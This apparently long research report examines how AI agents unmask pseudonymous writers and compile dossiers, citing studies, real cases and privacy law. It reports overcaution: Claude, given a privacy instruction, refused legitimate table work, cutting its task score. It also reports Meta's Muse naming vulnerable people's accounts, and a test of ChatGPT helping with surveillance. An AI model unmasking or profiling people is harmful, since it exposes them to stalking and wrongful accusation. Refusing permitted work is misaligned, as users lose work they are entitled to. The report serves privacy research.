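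One of the few tests on real documents about people who do not publish used court decisions. In 2023 Alex Nyffenegger and colleagues gave language models rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court without the parties' names. The models often named people from Wikipedia articles with the names masked, but they struggled with the rulings. The researchers judged the risk of re-identification to be minimal for the time being in the vast majority of cases.

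The contrast fits what Desai and colleagues later found with anonymous reviews and forum comments, where models did well on writers covered in their training data and badly on the rest. Few people in a tax or tenancy dispute are as well known as Wikipedia's subjects. The rulings are also harder to match than the interviews, because a private dispute often has no second public description. But the models of 2023 were far weaker than today's and relied mostly on their training data. A current agent with web search could search news reports and company registers, so the 2023 result no longer shows that the people in these rulings are safe from identification.

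### Three investigators and an agent

Lermen and colleagues say that their agent does in minutes what could take a human investigator hours. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, a later study involving three of the same researchers, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) hired professionals to measure the difference. They built an agent that starts with a named person and writes a dossier on them. The study is about practical obscurity, the US legal term for the protection people have because finding and joining scattered public facts about them costs too much.

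Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, describes the comparison. The agent and three private investigators, who charged an average of 72 dollars an hour, got the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, including questions about their family ties, romantic relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services, and spent about four hours on each case.

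| | Average cost per case | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The first two rows are the basis for the claim in the paper's abstract that agents match professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. With 12 or 13 questions per volunteer, the investigators' correct answers cost about $41 each and the agent's about $2.30. Raising the agent's score from 55 to 78 percent cost another $54 per volunteer, or nearly $19 for each extra correct answer, still less than half the investigators' average.

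Besides being cheaper, the agent answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could, even though the investigators were allowed to use AI themselves.

The comparison used only seven volunteers. Both sides investigated the same people, so a volunteer who was easy to research helped both, which makes the comparison fairer than one between two separate samples. But the gap could be much smaller or larger for people who leave fewer traces online, and it could also depend on how skilled the three chosen investigators were.

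The rules favoured the agent because the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use certain sources that are unavailable online. In an ordinary case, a five-minute phone call to a neighbour might answer what four hours of searching did not. The study therefore compares only online research, and provides little evidence about the full service that clients pay investigators for. This limitation matters less for practical obscurity, because nobody sends investigators to knock on doors for thousands of ordinary people, whereas an agent could research thousands online.

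A percentage of correct answers also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones. The second part of the study better shows how often the agent was wrong.

### What the volunteers found in their dossiers

Paleka and colleagues had the agent write dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers. According to Antipov, an average dossier contained 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about 100 dollars. The agent drew on social media, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. It had no access to closed government or company systems. The paper accurately describes its sources as ones "that anyone can query online", but people whose data were leaked did not choose to make them public.

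Eighty-nine of the volunteers read their dossiers in full and completed a questionnaire. On average, they rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10. About 80 percent found at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and the median volunteer marked 11 findings as surprising. In one dossier, the agent reconstructed the dates of two relationships and showed that they overlapped. In another, it worked out a home address that the volunteer believed was not anywhere online. A third described the disappearance of the volunteer's father, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know about.

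Some of this information came from what relatives and acquaintances had put online, so a person can be careful for years and still have a revealing dossier. The dossiers also contained sensitive facts about partners and family members, who had presumably not agreed to take part. Twenty-seven percent of the volunteers thought the information could do serious harm.

These ratings are more reliable than the judgements in the interview studies in one important way, because the volunteers know the truth about their own lives. The ratings are less reliable for findings about relatives, and some volunteers may not have wanted to confirm embarrassing findings. About 50 people did not complete the questionnaire, and their dossiers may have been better or worse than the others. Volunteers may also have a larger online presence than average, which would give the agent more to find.

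The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, multiplies this by the investigators' hourly rate to get about $2,200, compared with $100 for the agent. This ratio of 22 to 1 is close to the 18 to 1 of the first test, but it is much weaker evidence because the 30 hours are the volunteers' guess, and most people have never investigated anyone.

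### Errors in the dossiers

Nearly all the volunteers, 97 percent, found at least one error. This seems to conflict with a rating of 8.2 out of 10, but a long dossier will usually contain a mistake even if almost everything in it is true. Antipov reports that a detailed check of 20 dossiers found about 3 percent of the statements to be false and another 2 percent impossible to settle. If each statement has a 3 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, the probability that a dossier with *n* statements has at least one error is

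$$1-0.97^{\,n}$$

The chance of at least one false statement reaches 97 percent at 115 statements. A 12,800-word dossier probably has more than that. With one checkable statement per 40 words, it would have 320, about ten of them false.

Some of the errors were harmless, as when the agent mistook a cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. But in another dossier, it wrongly accused the volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements, an accusation that the volunteer said could end a career. According to 爱范儿, 13 percent of the false statements that the study assessed could have caused major harm. At that rate, a dossier with ten false statements, as in the example, would contain about one that could cause major harm.

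A reader who doesn't know the person can't easily tell which ten of the 320 statements are false. The other 310 make the dossier more convincing, since anyone who checks a few statements will probably find them correct. An employer who rejects an applicant because of an invented exaggeration may never say why, so the applicant would have no chance to correct the error. A human investigator can make the same mistake, but a dossier from one costs 2,200 dollars, so few people would ever have one written about them.

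### Hidden accounts

The profiling agent started with a name and enough further information to distinguish the volunteer from others with the same name, so it could search for pages that mention the person and discard those about namesakes. Someone who wants to unmask copperfinch has posts but no name, and an agent given those posts would have to work out who wrote them before it could run such a search. The scores of 55 and 78 percent therefore do not measure how often an agent could identify the owner of a pseudonymous account.

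The two tasks overlap when the agent looks for accounts that a known person keeps under another name, as in the search from LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News. Antipov reports that the agent did connect anonymous profiles with volunteers, and 爱范儿 mentions a volunteer whose long-standing anonymous social media account the agent found. Neither article says how many such accounts the agent found or how many volunteers had one, and both numbers are needed to calculate its success rate. Finding four hidden accounts would be a success rate of 80 percent if five volunteers had one, but 10 percent if 40 did.

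We would also need to know how often the agent attributed a stranger's account to a volunteer. Many people have no hidden account, so any account the agent finds for them is a mistake. Volunteers can recognise such mistakes immediately, so this study design is well suited to measuring the false-alarm rate, which the Hacker News experiment did not establish.

An attacker can use the first kind of agent to name the person behind an account and the second to write a dossier on that person. At the prices in these studies, this would cost little more than 100 dollars per account. But in the Hacker News test, 25 of the 251 names were wrong. Dossiers on those 25 people could be almost entirely accurate and still attribute the accounts to people who had never posted on Hacker News.

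## Identifications outside research

Tests have shown that an AI agent can name the owner of an account for a few dollars, but they don't measure how often anyone does this to people who have not agreed to take part. The best-known attempt to collect real attacks of any kind predates language models. In *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) searched the research literature up to October 2010. They excluded studies that only estimated a risk, such as uniqueness counts, and found 14 attacks in which somebody had re-identified people or records. The 14 include the Weld case, the AOL identification and the Netflix attack.

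### An average of 26 percent

The total number of records is known for 11 of the 14 attacks. In those 11, the attackers re-identified an average of 26 percent of the records, with a confidence interval of 5 to 48 percent.

Few of the attacks were close to the average. In five of the eleven, the share re-identified was below 0.1 percent, and in three it was 75 percent or more. The median was 4 percent, from the comparison of Netflix with IMDb, which re-identified two of 50 users. Some of the low figures also use the wrong denominator. For the Weld case, the review divides one patient by all 135,000 in the hospital data, although Sweeney was looking only for Weld. The average for health data alone, 34 percent, comes almost entirely from two small attacks. One re-identified 79 percent of 550 records. In the other, an expert witness in a court case identified 18 of 20 cancer patients from the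 type of cancer, the ZIP code and the date of diagnosis.

El Emam and colleagues give more weight to the finding that only two of the 14 attacks used data that the publisher had de-identified to an accepted standard, which means removing or coarsening much more than names. In one, researchers matched a sample of British census records to a household survey and found 219 unique matches, but the review lists only eight as confirmed. In the other, which the US health department commissioned, the attackers correctly re-identified two of 15,000 patients, or 0.013 percent. El Emam and colleagues conclude that the other 12 attacks show only that badly protected data are easy to re-identify.

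That is a fair reading of the evidence on hospital tables, though the evidence includes only two well-protected datasets. The researchers also had a stake in the question, because all of them did paid or public consulting on de-identification. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015), in *Correction*, added that El Emam had founded a company, Privacy Analytics. Even if the finding is right, it offers little reassurance about forum posts, because nobody de-identifies a forum before the public reads it.

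Later reviews have searched more widely but have not produced a better estimate of how many people were affected. In 2016, Henriksen-Bulmer and Jeary screened 10,873 database entries for *Re-Identification Attacks* and selected 220 papers to read closely. They found that most successful attacks combined several datasets. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* extended the search to November 2024 but concentrated on data in tables. The 2025 paper *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* still relies on the 2011 review's count of six attacks on health data, and notes that none involved clinical text.

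### Why published attacks are a poor sample

Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks, mostly to demonstrate a risk. Two others informed court judgments, and journalists carried out the last. This is unlikely to be the true mix of people who re-identify others. A researcher who succeeds can publish a paper, while one who fails may not write it up. A stalker, an employer or an intelligence service has good reason to keep a success secret. El Emam and colleagues mention an anecdote about an attack that the attacker would be unlikely to publish, in which a banker used loan applications to find out which of the bank's borrowers were in a cancer registry.

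The missing cases could therefore push the average in either direction. El Emam and colleagues calculated that 23 unpublished attacks with a success rate of 10 percent would have been enough to bring the average significantly below 26 percent. Even a perfect average would measure only how well attempted attacks work, not how many people attempt them.

### A priest's phone

In July 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, reported that a senior US priest had regularly used Grindr, a gay dating app. Its evidence was location data that phone apps had collected and a vendor had sold. The records identified only devices, but The Pillar linked one to the priest because it repeatedly appeared at his home and office. The Pillar then looked at where else the device had been and which app had sent the signals. The priest resigned just before the report appeared.

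This identification used the home-and-work pair from the census studies against a real person. As in the Weld case, the search began with a named man, so the only question was whether his phone was in the data. The Pillar said an independent firm had authenticated the data, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

In 2023 The Washington Post reported that a group of Catholics in Colorado had spent at least four million dollars on app data and shared what it learned about priests with bishops. The group had not publicized the project, which would be missing from any list of known attacks without the report.

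### Usernames that gave away addresses

Economics Job Market Rumors is a forum where economists gossip about jobs and colleagues, often abusively. Posters have no accounts. The site gave each of them a four-character username that changed between discussions so that readers could not track a person across them. In *Anonymity and Identity Online*, Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen (2024) showed that these usernames revealed the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) behind 66.1 percent of posts. They recovered 47,630 addresses using only public data.

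The site had computed each username from the poster's IP address and the number of the discussion. A username had four characters with 16 possible values each, so there were 65,536 usernames for about 4.3 billion possible addresses. A single username therefore fitted some 65,000 addresses, but several posts by the same person could narrow these down. In 1,000 posts from different discussions, a random address would fit 0.015 posts on average. If an address fits five of them, this is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the expected number of addresses that would do so by chance is only about 0.03, even among 4.3 billion.

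This calculation did not depend on what people wrote, so a poster who never mentioned a town, an employer or a research field was as exposed as one who mentioned all three. For posters who disclosed none of these details, a flaw in the site's software was a bigger threat than any language model, and they had no way of noticing it.

An IP address does not name a person, since it may belong to a household or a whole campus. Ederer and colleagues published results for institutions, not individuals. A university or an internet provider with old connection logs might be able to link an address to a person. Times Higher Education's *‘Toxic’ anonymous online posts linked to university IP addresses* quotes an objection that the study tried to expose mostly well-meaning users and was "deeply unethical, and may well be illegal". Ederer replied that it was not hacking. He was right that the data were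 public, but most users would hardly have thought that their usernames disclosed anything.

### Journalists with face search and style analysis

In September 2026 The Washington Post published a commentary on AI and anonymity by James Harkin, who directs the Centre for Investigative Journalism in London. Most of his examples involve faces. A member of the investigative group Bellingcat ran the wanted photograph of a fugitive from the Red Army Faction, a German terrorist group, through face-matching tools, which repeatedly matched it to a woman living in Berlin under another name. Police arrested her in February 2024. The arrest supports the match but does not show that the police used the same method. A historian and a Bellingcat volunteer also combined archives with face recognition to identify the probable gunman in a photograph of a Holocaust shooting, though he cannot be asked to confirm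 the result.

Only one of the examples depends on writing. A *New York Times* investigation used AI techniques to argue that a British computer scientist was probably Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. He denies it. *The Ghost in the Crypto Machine* (Bordoloi, 2026) concedes that the identification might be inconclusive but considers the method proof of AI's importance to journalism. This is backwards, because a method for identifying people is largely unproven until someone confirms that it identified the right person.

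This identification is especially open to doubt. Earlier studies of Nakamoto's style reached completely different conclusions, according to 隗延章 (2026) on the Chinese site Huxiu. One man had ranked near the top before the High Court in London ruled in 2024 that he was not Nakamoto and had forged documents on a large scale. Style analysis usually ranks a list of suspects, and somebody comes first even if the real author is not on the list. Nakamoto may also have disguised the writing. Most of the suspects belonged to a circle of cryptographers that had discussed software for doing this. The best proof would be a new message signed with one of Nakamoto's original cryptographic keys, but nobody has produced one.

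### What AI companies report

AI companies see some misuse directly because people ask their models for help with it. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a user with apparent links to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to find out who was funding an X account critical of that government. OpenAI said the model had returned only public information. OpenAI's account is evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't show that the user identified anyone.

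Such reports often deal with other kinds of abuse. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans 'false front' influence operations in Russia and Iran* that the bans OpenAI announced in October 2026 were for spreading political messages. The reports also cover only the accounts that a company has detected and chosen to describe. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer will not appear in them.

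Nobody has counted the people identified from their posts with the help of AI, and nobody is in a position to. Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026) provides the closest thing to a measure of demand. It describes how ClarityCheck, a people-search site where users upload photographs, accidentally left more than nine million image files open to the public. That suggests a great deal of searching, but the number of files is not the number of people searched for, some of the images were screenshots, and we cannot tell from the total how many searches found the right name.

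### Police and government tools

Clearview AI sells face recognition to law-enforcement agencies, which use it to search more than 70 billion public images, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI Biometrics News*. The company is now testing a prototype agent called InquiryIQ. It takes a face-search result and looks online for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates, according to Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts*, which relies on reporting by WIRED.

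Clearview confirms that it is testing the tool and says it has not released it to the police. It promises that a human would have to verify the output, and says automation could leave a clearer record of how investigators found something. As with the dossiers, a human who checks the facts may still miss an initial wrong match, because the facts could all be true of the wrong person.

There is less evidence about governments that want to unmask writers. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents* that the US immigration agency has hired a company to protect its staff from exposure online. A leaked memo describes the technology to employees as protection. Some people fear that the agency could use it to find whistleblowers, but they are not reporting that it has done so.

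### Meta's assistant

The clearest report of a consumer product linking pseudonymous accounts to names is about Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. Hunterbrook, a news outlet whose affiliated investment fund can trade on its findings, tested Muse for two days. According to Antipov, the journalists asked Muse to find members of vulnerable groups, such as undocumented immigrants, transgender teachers, and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts per request and sometimes added a full name or an employer from a web search.

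Muse also linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner and a private Instagram profile to a real person. In another case, it identified someone whose name news outlets had withheld for fear of persecution. It refused some requests, but inconsistently. Muse can search Facebook and Instagram posts much more extensively than other companies' assistants can, so an outsider could not easily have run the same searches before.

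The test is good evidence that Muse would attempt such work for an ordinary user, but much weaker evidence that its results are accurate. There is no list of which teachers are transgender or which immigrants lack papers, so nobody can calculate what share of the returned accounts belonged to the group. The test also does not show that anyone has used Muse to harm a person it named. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that several US states are investigating claims that Muse profiled users and exposed private data, including bank balances. The investigation does not by itself confirm these claims.

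### People wrongly identified

The best-documented mistakes come from face recognition, because an arrest leaves a record. In one case, software wrongly identified a Tennessee woman as a suspect in a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Police arrested her before she could show proof that she had been at home at the time. The West Fargo police later acknowledged the error. The software's manufacturer had said that trained professionals needed to corroborate its results independently.

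A *Washington Post* investigation, which Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI* summarises, found police across the US treating software matches as evidence of guilt, with little or no further investigation. The number of wrongful arrests the newspaper identified is a minimum, because suspects may never learn that a software match first led police to them.

Mistakes can also outlast the search that produced them. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* summarises a court filing from August 2026 about an investigation of protesters in Minnesota. Some of the Clearview results showed the wrong people, and those results were linked to the defendant in Department of Homeland Security databases. The size of Clearview's collection makes lookalikes hard to avoid. If only one in a billion pictures of strangers resembles the suspect closely enough to pass as a match, a search of 70 billion images will return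 about 70 false matches.

No comparable record exists for people whom an AI agent has wrongly named as the writer of someone else's posts. Such errors must occur if agents are being used this way, since even in the favourable Hacker News test one name in ten was wrong. They are also harder to disprove than a bad face match. The woman in Tennessee had evidence of where she was, whereas someone accused of being copperfinch would have to prove that they had not written a few hundred posts over several years. The platform's login records could show whether the accusation was true, but the accused person has no access to them. The real copperfinch could also clear them, but would have to give up the pseudonym to do so.

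## Which protections work, and what the law counts as anonymous

Once an AI agent has named someone, rightly or wrongly, that person can do little about it. Protection has to come earlier, either in the data or in what websites and AI models allow. Researchers best understand how to protect people in statistics drawn from large datasets.

### Differential privacy for released data

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for results computed from many people's data. The publisher adds random noise, so that any result is almost equally likely whether or not the data include a particular person. Formally, a procedure *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data and any set of results *S*,

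$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller *ε* means a stronger guarantee. With *ε* = 1, one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. At that level, Netflix could have published how many subscribers had watched one film by adding noise that typically shifts the count by about one. The noise makes no practical difference to a count of 100,000, but it hides whether any particular person is included. Each further result weakens the guarantee, because the values of *ε* add up.

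In their 2019 retrospective, Narayanan and Shmatikov favour differential privacy because it does not depend on guessing what an attacker knows, but they warn that a company can adopt it in name only. Other researchers found that Apple's version used an *ε* of 16 per day, which allows one person's data to make a result up to 8.9 million times as likely. Narayanan and Shmatikov describe the risk as over a million times worse than experts recommend. Because 8.9 million is a worst-case limit, Apple's users may have been much safer than it suggests, but a limit that high guarantees them almost no privacy.

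Differential privacy does not suit posts that people are meant to read, because each post is one person's data published word for word. A differentially private version of copperfinch's post about a radio would have to be almost as likely to appear if copperfinch had written about something else, so readers could learn very little about the radio from it.

Lermen and colleagues give a different reason. They write that *k*-anonymity and differential privacy both assume an attacker who uses direct matching or statistical queries. This is a fair criticism of *k*-anonymity, whose users must decide which columns an attacker might know. Differential privacy, however, holds against any attack, including one by a language model, but it is hard to produce readable text that satisfies it.

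### Masking and rewriting text

Companies usually protect text with software that masks names, addresses, dates and other recognisable items. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that such masking reduces the risk by an unknown amount but cannot guarantee privacy, because which words in free text are private depends on the context and nobody can specify them in advance. Software that removed everything potentially revealing might leave almost no text.

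*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) quotes a Reddit comment whose writer walked over to see the "left shark" live after their final exams. The comment names no place, so masking software leaves it unchanged, but the left shark was a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona. In another example, the writer says they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. Masking only one of these statements doesn't hide the writer's age, because the other still reveals it.

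Staab and colleagues therefore used one language model to infer a writer's personal attributes from the text and another to rewrite the passages those inferences relied on. Three rounds of this reduced the first model's accuracy from 66.3 to 45.3 percent. The method protected attributes better than Microsoft's commercial masking tool and left more readable text, which participants in a 50-person study consistently preferred. Even smaller models that can run on a user's own computer outperformed the commercial tool, so writers don't have to send their drafts to an AI company.

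An attacker usually needs several attributes at once, so lowering accuracy to 45 percent protects people more than it may seem to. If the errors are independent, the chance of guessing four attributes correctly falls from 19 to 4 percent. An attacker with hundreds of posts can make up for some of this by trying more attributes.

The rewriting also has to withstand future models, because someone who copies a post today can run a better model on it in five years, and the writer cannot rewrite the copy. Staab and colleagues did not test whether the method hides writing style. Hiding style matters most to prolific writers whom a model may already recognise. Rewriting also sometimes defeats the purpose of a post. Copperfinch could change "valve radios" to "old electronics", but would then get little help from a forum about valve radios.

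In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker can learn from text that its publisher has tried to anonymise. They took three random facts from a person's original record, reworded them, and searched the protected dataset for the record closest in meaning. A language model then judged how much of the original information the attacker could infer from that record. It judged that the attacker could infer 74 percent of the information in medical case descriptions that Microsoft's tool had masked.

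The 74 percent figure is not the share of patients an attacker could name. The attacker started with three facts from the record itself, which could include clinical details that a neighbour would not know. Masking software is also supposed to leave symptoms and diagnoses in place, so most of a record counts as leaked once the attacker has found the right one. The cases came from questions in the US medical licensing exam, whose writers may have made them more distinctive than ordinary notes. Still, such a high figure suggests that masking rarely stopped the attacker from finding the right record.

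Publishers can also train a model on the private texts and release only the new texts it generates. Xin and colleagues found that 48 percent of the information could still be inferred from such synthetic text. Training the model with differential privacy gave the strongest protection, but a language model answered the exam questions less accurately with these synthetic notes than with no notes, and the quality of the text fell by 36 percent.

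Chatbot users have a similar problem, because a chatbot often cannot fulfil a request without the sensitive detail. Yang and colleagues point out that asking for a therapist nearby suggests a mental-health problem even after software has removed the writer's age, city and diagnosis. Their program, PromptPET, runs on the user's device and can delete a detail, generalise it, replace it or surround it with plausible false ones. If it adds false details, it also removes the parts of the chatbot's answer that relate to them. By the researchers' measure, adding false details gave 45 percent more privacy than deleting or generalising the true ones.

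Yang and colleagues tested only single prompts and excluded the case of a provider comparing a user's prompts over time. Such a provider could infer that a detail is true if it recurs while the others change.

### Separate accounts, fewer details and false clues

Using separate accounts for separate subjects reduces the overlap that an attacker needs. In the film test by Lermen and colleagues, people who had mentioned only one film in both places were much harder to match than those who had mentioned at least ten. A new name gives much less protection to someone who keeps writing about the same things. The same researchers still matched about two-thirds of long Reddit histories across a gap of a year.

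Leaving out details helps too. Without the radio hobby, about 60 people would fit what copperfinch has revealed, instead of one or two. But it is hard to know what to leave out. Wang and Feamster's participants were hardly better than chance at judging what a model could infer from a text. A writer who avoids naming their town may still give clues to it by complaining about its bus fares. Using a model to test what can be inferred from a draft before posting it, as in the method of Staab and colleagues, could catch some of these clues.

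Deleting old posts is less reliable. It can hide them from an agent's web search, but not from someone who has already copied them, as AOL discovered in 2006. No experiment described here measured how much deletion reduces the chance of identification. 爱范儿 recommends closing unused accounts and tightening privacy settings, but notes that people have little control over what others upload about them.

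The same article describes a small test of false clues from the mass-profiling study by Paleka and colleagues. One volunteer planted misleading information online, choosing changes that were easy to reverse and would not attract attention. The volunteer thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the birth year and home town on social media, and shifted the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The agent's dossier described the clues as deliberate light obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend 5 percent more of its budget on checking, or about five dollars for a typical 100-dollar dossier.

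This case involved one person and a few decoys, and the agent already knew whom it was investigating, so it could compare each false clue with years of true information under the same name. A pseudonymous account gives an agent less to check clues against. If copperfinch had claimed from the start to live in another town, the posts might contain nothing to contradict it, and an agent would search among the wrong people. But an electrician in that other town might fit the description and get the blame.

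### Instructions and refusals in AI models

Developers of AI products can add a standing instruction to protect privacy. Ko and colleagues tested this protection by repeating their InferLink test, in which one person appears in both an identified and an anonymous table. The table below shows the share of cases in which the agent linked that person, and its task-completion score, with and without the instruction.

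| Request | Model | Person linked | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | GPT-5 | 85% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | Claude 4.5 | 92% → 7% | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| Find a specified person | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Find a specified person | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

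The last row shows the largest drop in score. Ko and colleagues attribute it to excessive refusal, because Claude also turned down legitimate work with the two tables. GPT-5's score hardly fell even though it stopped identifying the person, so the score must also reflect other parts of the task.

The results are more encouraging in the second row, where the user had not asked for anyone's identity. The instruction removed most of Claude's unrequested linking and lowered its task score only from 0.97 to 0.92. Each figure is based on 60 cases, so a result of zero is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 5 percent. For a company that wants to analyse customer data without accidentally identifying people, the instruction is worth the small drop in score. It does not protect against an attacker who runs their own agent and leaves the instruction out.

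Providers rely mainly on refusals to prevent deliberate misuse. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) reports how ChatGPT responded to 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance between March and May 2026. The requests ranged from planning camera networks to profiling individuals and unmasking anonymous accounts. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them, or 60 percent. It helped with all four requests that combined several kinds of surveillance and six of seven about physical infrastructure, but only two of seven about automated monitoring of people.

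Some of the requests could have come from someone with an ordinary technical job, such as setting up cameras in a company's vehicles, so not all 33 answers were necessarily failures. Hussain and Vincent also did not use a representative sample, and they ran each request only once, on whichever model ChatGPT offered to logged-out users, which OpenAI did not disclose. Simply asking was often enough to get advice about surveillance, but Hussain and Vincent did not test whether ChatGPT would identify someone itself.

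People who have seen their own dossiers disagree about how strict a model should be. According to 爱范儿, 42 percent of participants in the mass-profiling study thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile a person and 14 percent thought they should usually help, leaving 44 percent who supported neither rule. The same request can come from a stalker or from a tenant checking whether a landlord is honest, and the assistant often cannot tell which. The researchers want AI companies to make intrusive investigations of ordinary people a priority in preventing misuse, and to test new models for this ability before release, as they already do for cyberattacks.

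Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block such attacks, because each step can look harmless. People legitimately ask models to summarise profiles, find similar texts and rank candidates. This is a strong argument against judging each request separately. A provider that looks at everything an account does has a better chance of detecting an attack, since it is unusual to summarise thousands of strangers' posts and then compare them with named profiles. But the provider would have to inspect its users' activity, and the monitoring fails if the attacker divides the work among several providers or uses open models.

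An attempt to re-identify someone with a web-browsing agent is easier to recognise when the user openly asks for the name behind an account. Refusals may therefore stop many casual attempts, but a company or government agency with its own engineers could avoid them.

### Limits on bulk access

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how quickly outsiders can retrieve user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. They did not test these measures, but judging from their experiments, the measures would probably hinder searches across many accounts more than investigations of a single account. Searching for someone's account among 89,000 others requires the posts from all of them. If a forum let each visitor read 1,000 accounts a day, one visitor would need 89 days to collect those posts. The agent that starts with one account and looks for its owner needs only that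 account's posts, which it could collect in minutes.

Such limits therefore protect people from mass matching more than from a stalker who has already chosen a victim. They also don't protect data that somebody has already copied, or stop an assistant like Muse from searching posts on the platforms its owner runs. They would somewhat hinder researchers and archivists who rely on bulk access. A platform could make exceptions for them under contract, as Netflix promised in 2010 for any future release of its ratings.

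### The European test for anonymous data

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who handles personal data within its scope needs a legal basis, must inform the people concerned, and must generally let them see their data. Anonymous data are exempt. Data without names are still personal if someone could identify the individual by means "reasonably likely to be used". That likelihood depends on the cost, the time required and the available technology.

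Because cost is part of the test, anonymous data can become personal data without anyone altering them. Suppose a company published survey answers in 2016, when tracing a respondent would have taken an investigator several hours and cost a few hundred dollars. The company could plausibly argue that nobody would go to that trouble, but that argument is much weaker if an AI agent can do the same for four dollars.

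A low price does not settle the question, because a cheap search can still fail. Wen and Li, for example, verified 43 matches among 1,250 published interviews. The GDPR protects individuals, so on a literal reading those 43 transcripts would be personal data even if nobody could identify the other speakers. The publisher would not know in advance which transcripts these were.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied an earlier version of the test in *Breyer* (2016). Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal websites storing visitors' IP addresses. The websites could not name the visitors without information held by the visitors' internet providers. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for the website operator if the operator had legal means of identifying a visitor with the provider's help, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack.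 A means would not count if the law prohibited it, or if it took so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification was insignificant in practice.

The Court's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* is more relevant to forum posts because it concerned written comments. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the writers it would. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, objected.

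The Court held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that coded comments are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. They were personal data for Deloitte only if it could reasonably identify the writers. The Board could identify the writers, so it had to tell them about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

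Under this approach, whether a text counts as anonymous depends on who holds it. But when anyone can run an AI agent for a few dollars, holders differ less in what they can find out. Even if a code replaces the writer's name, the comment may say when they bought the shares, what job they had and how much they lost. A recipient that says it cannot identify the writer now has to consider what an agent with web search could do with those facts.

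In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The change needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments. In February 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities urged them to reject it, arguing that it went far beyond a technical adjustment.

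The clause about later recipients would matter most for public releases. A publisher often has no interest in identifying anyone, but some readers may. If the test covers only what the publisher would do, a dataset could count as anonymous for the publisher even though a reader with an agent could name people in it.

European law also recognises that collecting public facts can itself cause harm. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2014 case in which the Court of Justice ruled in favour of a man who wanted Google to stop linking his name to a 1998 newspaper notice about a debt. The newspaper could keep the notice online. The remedy worked because most people find such pages by searching for a name, but an agent that searches the newspaper's own site could still find the notice.

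### American health records and practical obscurity

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR, but a federal law, HIPAA, has detailed rules for health data. A hospital or insurer can treat records as de-identified after removing 18 kinds of information, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, full-face photographs and all dates more exact than a year. It can generally keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 residents. It also must not know of a way to identify a patient from what remains. Alternatively, a qualified expert can certify that the risk of identifying a patient is very small.

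The list works well against the kind of attack used on Governor Weld. Even in an area of just over 20,000 people, an average of about 125 share each combination of birth year and sex, assuming 80 birth years and two sexes. In the government-commissioned test that El Emam and colleagues reviewed, attackers correctly identified only two of 15,000 patients whose records met this standard.

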